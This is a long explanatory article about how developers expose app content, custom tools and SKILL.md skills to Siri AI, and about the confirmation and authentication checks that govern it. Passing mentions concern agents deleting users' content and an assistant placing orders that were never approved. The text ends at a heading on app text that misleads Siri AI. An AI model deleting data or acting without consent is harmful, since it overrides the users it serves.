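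There is little evidence so far of how well custom tools work. AI Strides, writing the day after the announcement, found no independent measurements in the reports it reviewed. Developers may have tested the November and December betas without publishing their findings, but no hands-on results with numbers have surfaced. The developers who complained over the summer were testing App Shortcuts and schemas in earlier versions of iOS 27, not custom tools.

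Apple's engineers told developers to expect to adjust the number of tools, their descriptions and their inputs repeatedly. That suggests some tools won't work reliably at first, but we can't tell from it how often Siri AI would add Maya to the Tigers correctly.

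## App content, personal context and what is on the screen

A tool can act only on content that Siri AI can find. To add Maya to the Tigers, Siri AI must find a team called the Tigers in Elite Hoops, so the developer has to make the app's teams available. Developers can add an app's content to a searchable store on the device, attach it to the parts of the screen that show it, or both.

The store is the **Spotlight semantic index**, which can be searched by meaning. Niemeyer gives the example of someone asking for their messages about movies with Flare, a unicorn in UnicornChat. If Flare mentioned only a film's title, a search for the word "movies" would miss the message, but a search by meaning can find it. Many search systems do this by turning each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *Explore advanced App Intents features for Siri and Apple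 Intelligence* (Apple, 2026), a June session for developers, covers the index in detail but doesn't explain Apple's own method.

The index works on the device, according to iClarified's *Apple Introduces Siri AI With Personal Context and Onscreen Awareness* (2026). A plant's details may still go to Private Cloud Compute when someone uses a Leafbook tool.

### Adding a favourite walk to the index

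Walk Mate is an app in which people save their favourite walking routes. Its developer made the routes searchable in Spotlight first, as Degirmenci (2026), in *Walk Mate’s first App Intents*, describes. The next step was to let Siri talk about them, which is the subject of Degirmenci (2026), in *Teaching Siri to talk about your favorite walks in Walk Mate*. This is a shortened version of the September code for the entity:

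```swift
struct WalkMatePlaceEntity: IndexedEntity {
    let id: UUID                   // tells this walk from the others

    @Property var name: String?    // Siri can say this

    var startLatitude: Double      // where the walk begins
    var startLongitude: Double

    // The code for display and search goes here.
}
```

`IndexedEntity` in the first line declares that walks can go into the index. The developer then chooses which properties to publish. Putting `@Property` in front of the name lets the Shortcuts app display it and Siri say it. The coordinates, which don't have this marking, are there so the app can later pass the walk's starting point to Maps.

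Walk Mate has to add walks to the index separately, because declaring the entity doesn't do so. It loads the saved favourites, turns each one into an entity and passes them all to the system with the `indexAppEntities` command. Degirmenci also lists each walk's name as a search keyword, so typing "Berlin" finds a walk with that name. Developers can make longer text searchable too, as Niemeyer does in UnicornChat by marking the body of each message.

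The app also has to keep the index up to date. Apple tells developers to add new content as people create it, update entries when important properties change, and delete entries for anything people remove. Walk Mate simply deletes all its walks from the index and adds the current ones again. If Leafbook didn't update the fern's entry after each watering, Siri AI could give the wrong date for the last watering.

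Spotlight needs an app to supply its content again when the system finds a problem with the app's index, according to Crosley's *App Intents in iOS 27*. Walk Mate has code for replacing particular walks or all of them. Apps that already handle such requests through Apple's older search framework can keep doing so.

With Leafbook's plants in the index, Siri AI could answer questions that don't use the app's own wording. If the developer has made each plant's light level searchable, someone could ask which of their plants would suit a dark corner, and Siri AI could match this to the ones that need low light.

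### What iOS 27.3 changed for indexed content

Walk Mate's entity doesn't follow any of Apple's schemas. Before 27.3, that was a serious disadvantage. Niemeyer told developers in June that Siri could only find or talk about entities that had a schema. Degirmenci worked around this by using Apple's schema for opening things and adding an App Shortcut, so people could say "Load Berlin in Walk Mate".

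Other developers weren't sure whether Siri AI could see their content. In the forum thread *IndexedEntities and Siri AI*, a developer whose app defines an entity for buildings worried that they had wasted a lot of time describing the app's actions and content for a system that couldn't use them. A reply recommended Apple's June session on the index.

From iOS 27.3, Siri AI can bring up any entity in the index, whether or not it fits a schema. This includes the buildings, the walks, Leafbook's plants and the hiking app's TrailEntity, once their developers have indexed them.

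Apple's wording leaves some doubt about how well this works. In the November note, quoted by Viticci, Apple used the verb "surface", promising that Siri AI can find an entity and show it. Answering a question that compares several entities is harder. Apple also said in June that search by meaning depended on the app's domain, and it is unknown whether Siri AI now searches walks as well as it searches messages.

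Some content is unsuitable for indexing because there is too much of it, it changes too often or it is stored on a server. An online shop with a million products, for example, wouldn't copy its whole catalogue onto every customer's phone. The app can instead receive the relevant words from a request and do the search itself. Niemeyer warns that developers then lose the system's search by meaning. Apple's sample music app, CosmoTunes, uses both methods, indexing playlists but looking up songs only when someone asks for one.

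Cassinelli reports that apps can also use a feature called RelevantEntities to signal to the system which entities matter most at the moment. Leafbook, for example, might select the plants due for watering.

### Personal context and onscreen awareness

Siri AI uses indexed content for **personal context**. MacRumors gives the example of someone asking which movie their brother recommended last week. To answer, Siri AI has to identify the brother, find his messages from that week and pick out the one that recommends a movie.

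Siri can also answer this kind of question from an app's own content. In *iOS 27, Your App, and Siri*, Morgan imagines a coach asking "what team did I last make a play for in Elite Hoops?" The app's entity for plays would presumably need to include each play's team and date, not just its name.

The table compares personal context with **onscreen awareness**.

| | Personal context | Onscreen awareness |
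|---|---|---|
| Source | Messages, mail, photos and other content in the index | The current screen |
| Timing | Anything saved earlier, even if the app is closed | The moment of the request |
| What the developer supplies | Indexed entities, kept up to date | Annotations that link entities to the screen |
| Example in Leafbook | "When did I last water the kitchen fern?" | "When did I last water this one?" |

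Siri can read the text on a screen without the developer's help, but Apple describes this as "limited to exactly what's in the pixels". In a music app's list of tracks, for example, Siri can read the titles but can't play the tracks, and it may be unable to name the artist if the name isn't visible.

A **view annotation** fills this gap. It is a line of code that attaches an entity's identifier to the part of the screen showing that entity. Siri AI can then get the rest of the information from the app and use the entity in an action. Apple offers several versions for different kinds of screen:

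- If the screen is about one main thing, such as the fern's own page in Leafbook, the developer attaches the entity to the screen as a whole, using a feature called NSUserActivity.
- If it shows several things, each gets its own view annotation.
- A long list can have one annotation that supplies identifiers as the system needs them. This also covers items that the person has selected and then scrolled out of sight.
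- A drawing needs a special annotation because the system can't tell what its parts represent. CosmoTunes uses one for a picture of a song's notes, and Elite Hoops could use one for a diagram of a play.

When an app shows a list, people can say things like "play the third one". If the app doesn't respond quickly, Siri may ask what the person means or play something else. Apple therefore lets the app supply just a short text description of each entity on the screen, without loading all the details from its database.

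Developers can also attach entities to notifications, alarms and whatever is playing. Someone who hears a UnicornChat message announced on AirPods can reply without naming the sender, and someone listening to a song can ask for the live version.

The developer of a hiking and cycling app tested onscreen awareness before 27.3 and described the test in the forum thread *Siri AI’s onscreen awareness can’t understand an AppEntity without a schema?*. The developer wanted cyclists and trail runners, who can't easily look at a screen, to be able to ask how far they still have to go. The app had several tabs of workout data, and the developer attached an entity containing the data to the screen. Siri could give the distance covered and the distance remaining, which were on the visible tab, but not the heart rate or average speed, which were on other tabs.

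The developer could see that the system had run the code for fetching the entity, so the annotation had some effect, but Siri didn't use what it fetched. The developer suspected that the missing schema caused this, which fits what Niemeyer said in June, although a single test can't rule out other causes. Apple said in its November note that all apps can now use onscreen awareness more easily, but it is unknown whether this screen works in 27.3. The developer also wanted people to be able to ask by raising their wrist, but Apple didn't include watchOS in the Developer Preview.

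### Passing content from one app to another

Other apps can use content found in one app only if that app's developer offers it in a form they accept, such as text, an image or one of the system's shared types. A messaging app, for example, can't process a Leafbook plant directly.

Niemeyer demonstrates this with the unicorns in UnicornChat. Other apps can't read UnicornChat's contact entity, so Niemeyer adds code that exports it as an IntentPerson, Apple's shared type for a person. If someone looking at a unicorn's page says "call this contact", the system can pass that IntentPerson to an app that makes calls, so UnicornChat doesn't need any calling code.

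When UnicornChat receives a person from another app, it can look for a matching unicorn among its existing contacts or create a new one. Apps often need both options. For example, a calendar app adding a guest to a party might match someone already on the guest list, but would have to create an entry for a newcomer.

The first app determines how much information it shares. Walk Mate exports only a walk's starting point, so Maps could give directions there but couldn't guide anyone along the route.

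Siri can also continue a conversation about the kitchen fern on another device, such as a Mac, if Leafbook uses the same identifier for the fern on both devices and declares that it does. Crosley notes that apps that identify the same item differently on each device have to fix this first.

### Sending the favourite sneakers

An example in Apple's documentation, quoted by Viticci, combines most of these steps. A user says "send my favorite sneakers to my partner" and names a messaging app. Siri finds the sneakers the user has added to their favourites, works out who the partner is, finds the partner in Contacts and sends the sneaker information.

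The facts come from several places:

| What Siri AI needs | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The favourite sneakers | The shopping app, through the entities it has indexed |
| Who the partner is | Apple doesn't specify; probably the relationships saved in Contacts |
| How to reach the partner | Contacts |
| Which app should send the message | The request itself |
| A version of the sneakers that can go in a message | The shopping app, which exports it |
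| The action that sends the message | The messaging app |

The request doesn't name the shopping app. Siri AI finds the sneakers by searching the index, which now works even though Apple has no domain for shopping. The shop only needs to index the customer's favourites, not its whole catalogue, but it has to mark them as favourites. If the app indexed every product the customer had looked at without marking the favourites, Siri AI could not reliably choose the right pair.

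Apple's description is least clear about how Siri AI identifies the partner. Contacts lets people record relationships, and Siri has long used these for requests such as "call my wife". Siri AI might also infer relationships from messages, but Apple doesn't say so in the example. Apple does seem to be building something more ambitious: Levytam (2026) reports in *Apple Developing Siri AI 'Memory Graph' for Personal Context* that code findings point to a memory system covering relationships, routines and health. Important parts of it are unfinished, so the sneakers example presumably doesn't rely on it.

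The shop's developer decides what the partner receives, which might be a picture and a link to the product page or only the name of the shoe. If the customer has several favourite pairs, Siri AI may have to ask which one to send. It can then show the title, subtitle and image the developer chose for each entity, which makes it easier to tell two pairs of white sneakers apart.

### Changing the address of a ride

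In Benjamin Mayo's ride-sharing example, quoted by Tsai, a passenger says "change the ride address". Siri AI can identify the app from the Live Activity, but the request still lacks the new address. The passenger can add it, or Siri AI can ask for it. If a friend has just texted a restaurant's address, Siri AI might get it from personal context, provided the passenger makes clear which message they mean. The ride-sharing app supplies the current ride and the action that changes its destination, and it has to check whether the driver can still accept the change.

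Navigation apps that use the Maps domain could already report to the system when someone starts a route by hand. If that person then asks Siri in the car to add a stop, Siri can identify the route. In 27.3, a Live Activity serves a similar purpose for apps with custom tools, which may not fit any domain.

The help lasts only as long as the Live Activity. After the ride, one of the other conditions Gubarenko reports would have to apply, so the passenger might need to name the app. It is unknown how Siri AI would choose between two ride-sharing apps with Live Activities running at the same time.

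### What Siri AI can't find

Siri AI can use only the information that reaches it, and an app may hold much more. Walk Mate's map shows a whole route, but its entity contains only the name and starting point. If someone asks Siri AI for their longest favourite walk, the entity doesn't include the distances needed to answer. The first version of the code did include the distance for some walks, because it used the distance as a title when the user hadn't named the route.

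The same limit applies to the game plan in Elite Hoops. Morgan says "the context has to come from somewhere", and in the press break example the coach provides it.

The coach could also make the plan available in advance. If Elite Hoops let coaches save a plan for each game and indexed it with the date, Siri AI could look up that night's plays. It might also find the plan through personal context if there were a text to Coach Jones about it. Siri AI can't find a plan that is only on a whiteboard in the locker room.

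Even the plays need descriptive text. In Morgan's example, the coach has put "press break" in their names or notes. A search for press break plays would probably miss a play called "Number 7" with no notes, even if its diagram showed the right movements.

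## Skills: written instructions for requests with several steps

Once an app has tools and searchable content, Siri AI can combine several actions by itself, as in the request about Maya and the Tigers. Other requests require more knowledge of the app. Someone who tells Leafbook "I'm away for two weeks, sort out the plants" hasn't named an action, so Siri AI could list every plant, set a reminder for each one, or even record waterings that haven't happened.

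For requests like this, the developer can write a **skill**, a Markdown file inside the app with instructions for combining the app's actions. A skill is only text and performs no actions itself. Siri AI reads it before choosing tools, each of which does one thing, such as recording a watering. In documentation quoted by Viticci, Apple explains that Siri has information about an app's intents and entities but may need guidance on which intent suits a complex request. Developers can specify which intent to use for each step, the order of the steps, how to settle ambiguities, and "what not to do".

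### Writing the file

The file is always named SKILL.md. It begins with a name and a description, and the instructions follow in ordinary language. Leafbook's developer might write this one:

```
---
name: holiday-watering
description: Plan plant care for holidays and other trips away.
---
Find out when the trip starts and ends. If either date is
missing, ask for it.

Use the find thirsty plants tool to list the plants that will need water between those dates. Then use the create reminder tool once, with all of those plants in a single reminder.

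Do not use the log watering tool. It is only for watering
that has already happened.
```

These few lines contain all four kinds of guidance: which tools to use, what order to use them in, what to do about missing dates, and which action to avoid because it would spoil the plants' records.

The skill refers to the "log watering tool", although the app intent's name in the code is `LogWatering`. According to Gubarenko, Apple's engineers recommended this kind of plain wording at the November session, such as "get car tool" instead of the name a programmer would use. They also said that a tool's name, its description and the skill's instructions should reinforce each other. If Leafbook's developer had titled the watering tool "Add Hydration Event", Siri AI might not connect it with the skill.

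To put the file into the app, the developer adds a skills bundle to the project in Xcode. Morgan gives the layout, which for Leafbook would be:

```
Skills.skillsbundle/
└── Skills/
    └── holiday-watering/
        └── SKILL.md
```

Xcode validates the bundle and compiles it into the app, so people get the skill when they install Leafbook and don't have to set anything up. An app can have several skills, each in its own folder.

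### How Siri AI loads a skill

Siri AI first gets a list of skill names and descriptions, then reads the full instructions only for a skill it has picked. Viticci found four names for parts of this process in the software of the first iOS 27.3 beta. The table shows how they apply to the holiday request, in the order their descriptions suggest.

| Name in the beta | What it is for | In Leafbook |
|---|---|---|
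| `available_skills` | Lists the names and descriptions of the skills Siri can choose from | Siri AI sees that `holiday-watering` is about trips away |
| `view_skill` | Loads the instructions for one skill | Siri AI opens that skill's file |
| `activated_skill_instructions` | Holds the loaded instructions for the current turn of the conversation | Siri AI reads that it needs both dates |
| `get_skill_response` | Receives the skill's result or a follow-up question | Siri AI asks when the trip starts |

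Developers don't have to use any of these names. They belong to the agentic planner, the part of Siri AI that chooses tools. Because the planner can read skills while working on a request, Apple doesn't need to update iOS whenever an app adds one. Viticci sees this as evidence of how adaptable the new Siri is. In a passage quoted by Six Colors' *Siri AI keeps on improving* (2026), he argues that Apple couldn't have expanded it so soon after launch without "a flexible orchestration layer", the software that coordinates the model and its tools.

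The code names don't show whether the list includes skills from every app on the device or only from apps whose tools are available at that moment. The words "current turn" suggest that Siri AI may have to load a skill again when the person replies, but Viticci doesn't describe a test of this.

Loading a skill in stages saves space in the model's input. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The input must also hold the person's request, the earlier conversation, the tool descriptions and any content from apps. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the open format that Apple's skills follow, estimates that a skill's name and description take about 100 tokens and recommends keeping its instructions under 5,000.

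If a person's apps contain 50 skills of the maximum recommended length, loading them all would take about 250,000 tokens. Loading only their names and descriptions takes about 5,000, and the instructions for one skill add at most 5,000 more, for a total of about 10,000. Apple hasn't said how many tokens Siri AI can take as input. The engineers mentioned a limit of 8,000 tokens for the model that developers can run on newer devices, but a different model handles tools on Private Cloud Compute.

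The drawback is that Siri AI has to choose a skill from a description of a sentence or two. If the description is poor, Siri AI may never open the file, however good the instructions are. The specification gives "Helps with PDFs" as a poor description and advises developers to state what the skill does and when to use it, including words people are likely to use. "Helps with plants" would be equally poor for Leafbook because it applies to almost anything people do in the app.

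Similar skills are especially easy to confuse. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) tested a small search model that matched tasks to skills by their descriptions. When the wrong skills were chosen at random, the model's first choice was right 97.7% of the time in a group of five and 84.1% in a group of 100. When the wrong skills resembled the right ones, these figures fell to 70.5% and 53.4%. Siri AI uses much larger models and may do far better, but a developer with two overlapping skills would still be wise to merge them or describe the difference clearly.

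### The limit of 32 tool calls

Gubarenko reports that Siri can make up to 32 tool calls within a skill. Each use of a tool counts as one call, so this limit is separate from the maximum of 40 tools per app. Even if an app has only three tools, Siri could reach the 32-call limit by using them repeatedly.

Suppose someone with twelve plants is going away, and Leafbook's tools handle one plant at a time. Siri AI would have to check each plant, look up how much water it needs and create a reminder, making 36 calls in total, four more than allowed. With tools that accept a list of plants, the same job takes three calls. The holiday skill therefore asks for a single reminder.

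Neither Gubarenko nor Voorhees, who also reports the limit, explains what happens when a request needs a 33rd call. If Siri AI stopped there, the last few plants would have no reminder, and their owner might not notice. Gubarenko doesn't say whether the same limit applies when Siri AI chains tools without a skill.

The age of the device makes no difference. The engineers said that skills have no additional restrictions on older devices that support Apple Intelligence.

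### Placing an order in a shopping app

Apple's example of a skill is for a shopping app. It covers an order from product search through cart, payment and delivery to confirmation. Each stage uses different tools, and a short request can leave something unspecified at every stage.

A customer might say "order more of the coffee I like", which could mean a coffee they have marked as a favourite or the one they buy most often. The developer could write an instruction to check favourites first, then past orders, and to ask the customer which one they mean if several still match.

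With an instruction to repeat the amount from the last order, Siri AI wouldn't need to ask the customer how much coffee to add to the cart. The cart may also contain a kettle that the customer added last week and hasn't decided to buy. Siri AI could order the kettle along with the coffee, so the skill should include an instruction to mention anything else in the cart before going on.

A customer may have two payment cards and three delivery addresses. Siri AI can reasonably use the saved defaults for coffee, but if the customer has just said they're staying with their parents, it should ask about the address.

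Finally, a customer who says "order" may want to buy the coffee immediately or see the price first. The skill can settle this with an instruction to show the items, total and address, and to place the order only after the customer agrees.

A fixed script would handle this request badly, because a customer who has already filled the cart doesn't need to search, and one who changes their mind about the coffee has to search again. The engineers recommended skills for flexible sequences like this and single tools for fixed ones.

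### Finding and sharing a coach's plays

Morgan's draft skill for Elite Hoops, `coaching-library`, mostly explains what coaches mean when they ask for plays, drills and practice plans, and sets almost no fixed order of steps. The requests in this table are invented, and the instructions summarise Morgan's.

| A coach's request | What is unclear | Morgan's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| "Find something for beating a full-court press" | The coach describes an idea and doesn't name a play | Start with the coach's goal, then look for matches in names, notes and other properties |
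| "Open that one again" | Which play the coach means | Keep using the item already selected, and ask if it is unclear |
| "What do we have for defence?" | Whether the coach wants general advice or their own material | Use the saved content when reviewing the library |
| "Note that the players need more space" | Whether to replace the existing notes | Add to them unless the coach asks for a replacement |
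| "Tuesday's shooting drill ran too long" | Whether the comment is about the drill in general or about that practice | Distinguish the reusable drill from its use in one practice |
| "Send it to Coach Jones" | Which Jones, and possibly which play | Clarify the recipient or selection before sharing |

The instruction about drills shows why an app's own developer has to write the skill. Elite Hoops stores a drill once and lets coaches use it in many practices. Siri AI could attach a comment about Tuesday's practice to the drill itself, where the coach would see it every time, or to that practice, where it belongs. General knowledge of basketball doesn't include how this app organises its drills.

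The instruction about notes protects the coach's work. A tool for editing notes might replace the whole text with whatever it receives, so even a clear request like "Note that the players need more space" could erase a season's comments.

Morgan introduces the file as "something like" what a developer could write and doesn't report how Siri AI responded to it.

### The skills Apple wrote

Apple included three of its own skills in the first beta of iOS 27.3, according to Viticci. One contains instructions for selecting and editing text in the Notes app. To shorten the second paragraph of a note, for example, Siri AI has to find that paragraph, select it and change it without altering the rest.

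Viticci also describes skills for managing files, which are presumably the other two. In these, Apple explains its tools by comparing them with bash commands, which programmers type to copy, move and delete files. Language models are trained on large amounts of programming text, so they can usually interpret these commands well. A model can therefore use the bash command for moving a file to work out what Apple's equivalent tool does.

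Other developers could use this technique by comparing an unfamiliar action with one the model can probably already handle. Viticci doesn't report whether the comparisons made Siri AI more accurate.

### The Agent Skills format and other assistants

Anthropic developed the SKILL.md format for its assistant, Claude, and published it as an open standard on 18 December 2025, according to its article *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). The article compares writing a skill to preparing a guide for a new employee. API Evangelist reports that a wide range of AI products have since adopted the format, and Viticci writes that Apple now fully supports it.

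The standard requires only a name and a description. The name can have up to 64 characters, using only lowercase letters, numbers and hyphens, and must match the skill's folder name. The description can have up to 1,024 characters. Developers may also add details such as a licence. API Evangelist warns that fields outside the standard work only in the product that introduced them.

A skill's folder can also hold reference documents, templates and small programs. For instance, Anthropic's skill for PDF files has a separate document with advice on filling in forms, which Claude opens only when there is a form to fill in. The skill also includes a program that lists the fields in a PDF, which Claude can run without reading the code or the PDF. None of the reports on Siri AI mention it running programs from an app's skills, so it is unknown whether Apple supports that part of the format.

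Because the format is open, the developer Steve Troughton-Smith expects a skills bundle to guide Siri "and, clearly, any agent like Claude or Codex", as he writes in a post quoted by Tsai. The instructions are ordinary text, so another assistant could understand them. If Claude read Morgan's file, it would learn the difference between a drill and its use in one practice.

Claude still couldn't add a note to that practice unless Morgan also offered the action another way, such as through an MCP server. If the server had its own "edit coaching notes" tool, instructions that follow the advice to name tools in plain language could work for both assistants with few changes. Claude would also need access to the file, which is inside the app. Troughton-Smith's post doesn't describe trying this.

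Apple also uses the format for skills that guide AI coding assistants. The Xcode 27 beta came with about half a dozen of these, on subjects such as security and testing. Lemeden's *Using Xcode 27 Skills with Any Harness* explains how to export them for use in Claude Code and similar programs. They help developers write apps, unlike the skills in an app's bundle, which help Siri AI when someone uses the app.

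### What a skill can't do

A skill adds no new abilities. As Morgan says, "The app intents still do the work." If Elite Hoops had no tool for editing notes, the instruction to add to existing notes would be useless.

Siri AI may also fail to follow a skill. The engineers stressed that a skill guides the model but doesn't guarantee the sequence of steps, and that Siri can still call a tool directly. In the shopping app, an instruction to wait for the customer's agreement therefore isn't enough to prevent an unwanted order. The developer should build that check into the tool that places the order, so that it runs every time. The next section covers careless or hostile instructions in skills.

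Research on other assistants suggests that good skills help. *SkillsBench* (2026) compared 18 combinations of AI models and agent software on 87 tasks, with and without skills. Skills raised the success rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points, with gains ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 points depending on the combination. Concise instructions worked better than exhaustive documentation, which supports keeping Leafbook's skill to a few lines.

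These figures may overstate the improvement an average developer would see. *Skill Coverage* (2026) explains that the benchmark uses skills from the top quarter of a collection ranked by quality, and a first attempt at an app skill may well be worse. *SkillsBench* also did not test any of Apple's models, so the size of any improvement in Siri AI is unknown.

Developers therefore have to find out whether a skill is worth having. Anthropic advises them to run typical tasks without one, see where the assistant does poorly, and write instructions for those problems. Morgan could begin with the request about Maya. If Siri AI already adds the player and opens the team correctly, that request doesn't need a skill. Siri Evaluations, Apple's framework for testing tool choices, can also check whether Siri AI picks the right skill.

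*Skill Coverage* points out that an assistant may complete a task while using only part of what its skills describe, so a successful result doesn't show that Siri AI followed all the instructions. Suppose Morgan uses a play without notes to test the instruction to preserve existing notes. Siri AI saves the coach's comment and the test passes, but it would also have passed if Siri AI had ignored the instruction and replaced the notes. The test needs a play that already has notes, and it should check that they are still there afterwards.

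## What "no new entitlement" means and which checks remain

As far as anyone has reported, Leafbook's developer can mark a tool, index the plants and write a skill without first asking Apple. Rijo (2026), in *Apple opens Siri AI to all developers, but apps can't ship it*, describes this as "no new entitlement". An **entitlement** is a permission in an app's code signature, which identifies the developer and shows that nobody has altered the app since it was signed. If an app lacks the entitlement for a protected feature, the system won't let the app use it.

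### How an entitlement works

SiriKit, Apple's older framework for Siri, required one. A developer who wanted Siri to add tasks to their app opened the project in Xcode and switched on the Siri capability. Xcode then added these two lines to a small file:

```xml
<key>com.apple.developer.siri</key>
<true/>
```

When Xcode signed the finished app, it copied the lines into the signature. Apple also issues a provisioning profile, a file that lists the entitlements a developer may use for a particular app. If the app's signature includes an entitlement that the profile doesn't list, the app won't install on an iPhone. Adding the lines after signing doesn't help, because any change breaks the signature.

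Any member of Apple's paid developer programme can switch on the entitlements for Siri and health data. Apple grants others only on request. For example, an app needs Apple's approval to send critical alerts, which make a sound even on a muted phone. Apple intends these alerts for purposes such as medical warnings and home security, so Leafbook would have little chance of getting approval to use them for plant-watering reminders.

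A developer gets an entitlement from Apple before the app reaches anyone's phone, and the user's consent is separate. SiriKit required both, so the developer also had to write a sentence explaining why the app needed access to Siri. The iPhone displayed this sentence when it asked the user for permission.

Developers could switch on the Siri entitlement themselves, so it was never much of an obstacle. SiriKit's list of domains kept a hiking app out. App Intents has worked without the Siri entitlement since 2022. In November, Apple removed the need for a schema, not an entitlement, and it seems to have added no entitlement in the schema's place. An app that supports both SiriKit and App Intents, like the one in *Supporting legacy INAddTasksIntent and the new .reminders.createReminder App Intent schema*, keeps the Siri entitlement for its SiriKit code.

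### The evidence that apps don't need one

The phrase "no new entitlement" is Rijo's, not Apple's. *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, Apple's November announcement, refers to "any developer" and "any app" and doesn't mention entitlements for Siri AI. Two days later, someone asked Apple's engineers why existing actions had to opt in. Gubarenko's account of their answer describes a small code change and doesn't mention a form or an approval. None of the developers Tsai quotes mentions having to obtain an entitlement either.

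The conclusion therefore rests on the lack of any mention of an entitlement, not on a statement from Apple that apps don't need one. That is some evidence, because Apple usually tells developers when they have to apply. On the same news page, it directs them to a request form for Bundles and Suites, a new way of selling several subscriptions together, and announces licence terms for the App Replacement Entitlement. But several of the developers in Tsai's post were reacting to the news and hadn't yet built anything, so they might not have run into a requirement.

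The rules could also change before release. According to Rijo, Apple warns in its documentation that the App Intents programming interface and Siri's behaviour may change during the preview. Apple has also promised "more details about the terms and usage policies" for Siri AI. Those could still include an entitlement for some apps, such as those that move money, although nothing published so far suggests this.

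Companies have had trouble finding out which terms apply. In the forum thread *Are there specific developer integration terms or agreements for Siri*, a developer describes an app that shows people their work schedules and submits time-off requests. The company's lawyers wanted to see the agreement covering its use of Siri, but the developer had found only Section J of Apple's general licence agreement and the review and design guidelines. The developer pointed out that Apple Maps has its own developer terms.

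### Claude and ChatGPT inside Siri

Reported talks about entitlements for outside AI providers, such as the makers of Claude and ChatGPT, concern a different feature, in which Siri passes a question to another company's model and that model writes the answer. With a tool, Apple's assistant interprets the request, and the other company's app only performs an action. An entitlement for answering questions inside Siri would not affect whether Leafbook needs one to record a watering. The Claude app could presumably offer Siri AI a tool, such as one for opening a saved chat, and would then be in the same position as Leafbook.

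Apple has been more cautious about AI that acts on its own. On the day of the announcement, AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026) reported comments by Apple's John Ternus about agentic tools, which carry out longer jobs independently. Ternus said Apple wanted them in Siri AI, but only once it could be sure people understood the risks. MacRumors' *Apple Working on Plan to Allow AI Agent Apps* (2026) reported that Apple was also planning how to allow AI agents into the App Store as apps while avoiding the problems people had had with rogue agents deleting content.

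### What the developer exposes and what the user allows

Without an entitlement to apply for, five checks still stand between a request and its result:

| Check | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions and content to offer | The developer | While building each version of the app |
| Whether Siri AI may use the app | The user | When Siri AI asks, before it reads from the app |
| Whether an action needs confirmation | The developer, or Apple through a schema; the user then answers | Just before the action takes effect |
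| Whether an action needs an unlocked device | The developer, or Apple through a schema; the user then unlocks it | When the request arrives |
| Whether the app may be in the App Store | Apple | Before the first release and each update |

The first check is the developer's choice, since Siri AI can use only the actions and content that an app offers it. One app also can't call another's app intents directly, so the request has to go through Siri or Shortcuts, according to the premise of a question in Apple's summary of a June lab.

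NowSecure, which sells security testing for mobile apps, points out that developers give up control over when an action runs. In a shop's own app, customers might have to go through an address page before they can order. Siri AI can call the order action without opening that page, so if the shop checks the address only there, the developer has to move the check into the action's code. NowSecure advises companies to list all their existing app intents and decide which ones need authentication or confirmation. NowSecure has a commercial interest in this advice, but the advice follows from how App Intents works.

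Some companies may prefer not to offer Siri any of their apps' features. MacRumors, citing The Information, reports that Apple had contacted developers by May about letting the new Siri use features such as flight booking, and that some developers were hesitant.

The next check is the user's permission. Lovejoy reports that when testers asked about their car batteries in July, Siri asked to use the Tessie app before answering. That account is brief and covers one kind of information in an early beta. It is unknown whether users have to agree only once, whether their consent covers actions as well as information, and whether custom tools in 27.3 trigger the same request.

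Letting Siri AI use an app doesn't give the app any new access to the phone. If someone has refused to share their location with a walking app, the app still can't get it when the request comes through Siri AI. Apple's *App Intents updates*, a list of changes to the framework, includes an error for this situation, so the action can show the person which permission is missing.

### Confirmation and locked devices

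According to NowSecure, each of Apple's schemas includes information about how risky its action is, and the system asks for confirmation before running the riskier ones. If the person declines, the action doesn't run. A schema also sets a default rule for authentication, for instance with Face ID or a passcode.

A custom action has no schema to inherit these settings from. NowSecure was writing in August, before custom tools existed, and it is unknown whether Apple has since given them defaults of their own. The safe course is for the developer to set both. In a shopping app, a simplified tool for placing an order might look like this:

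```swift
@AppIntent(.tool)
struct PlaceOrder: AppIntent {
    static let title: LocalizedStringResource = "Place the Order"
    static let authenticationPolicy: IntentAuthenticationPolicy =
        .requiresLocalDeviceAuthentication

    func perform() async throws -> some IntentResult {
        try await requestConfirmation(
            actionName: .order,
            dialog: "Order everything in your cart now?")
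        // Send the order to the shop here.
        return .result()
    }
}
```

The code stops at `requestConfirmation` until the customer answers. If they say no, the line that sends the order never runs. This check is therefore more dependable than an instruction in a skill, which Siri AI may fail to follow. A real shop would also include the items, total and address in the question.

Developers don't have to ask for confirmation every time, because Apple's list includes a way to request it only when the person's situation meets a condition. Since June, an app can also indicate that an entity is shared or public, so that the system asks for confirmation before a destructive or sensitive action on it. If Leafbook let flatmates share a list of plants, one of them could delete the fern for everybody, so a confirmation would make sense even if deleting a private plant didn't need one.

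Too many confirmation requests would defeat the purpose of asking by voice. People don't want to confirm every watering, and if they have to say yes twelve times a day, they soon stop listening to the question. For small mistakes, developers can use another Apple feature that lets an app intent reverse its own effect. Leafbook could remove a watering that Siri AI had recorded for the wrong plant, but undo is less help with a coffee order that has already shipped.

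The authentication setting matters when a phone is lying locked on a desk and a passer-by speaks to it. *app intents ref*, a reference page for developers, lists three possible settings:

- `alwaysAllowed` lets the action run on a locked device. It would suit recording a watering.
- `requiresAuthentication` makes the person authenticate first, which would suit reading someone's work schedule.
- `requiresLocalDeviceAuthentication` requires them to do so on the device that runs the action. The shop's order tool uses this one.

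If the developer of the time-off app forgets to set an authentication rule, a colleague might be able to pick up a locked phone and request a week's leave in its owner's name. NowSecure warns that the system doesn't apply such a rule to every app intent automatically, so the developer needs to test each intent on a locked device.

### App Review

Apple's staff examine apps before they appear in the App Store, a process called App Review. For the new integrations, this starts when submissions open in the spring.

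Apple recently made its long-standing ban on hidden, dormant or undocumented features a separate rule, 2.5.19. The rule covers apps that misrepresent their function during review and then change after approval. Apple can remove such an app from the App Store and its developer from the developer programme. Apple says that last year it kept more than 150,000 apps with safety issues from reaching customers and closed over 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse.

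Rule 2.5.19 would seem to cover a tool whose behavior differs from its description, though the rule isn't specific to Siri AI. Tool descriptions and skills come inside the app, so reviewers will have them. Apple hasn't said whether reviewers will read each skill or try the tools with Siri AI. Calling a tool with one plain request wouldn't show how Siri AI handles it when dozens of other tools are available.

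Review also can't cover text written after Apple approves the app. A shopping app, for example, may download new product descriptions and customer comments every hour.

### When an app's text misleads Siri AI

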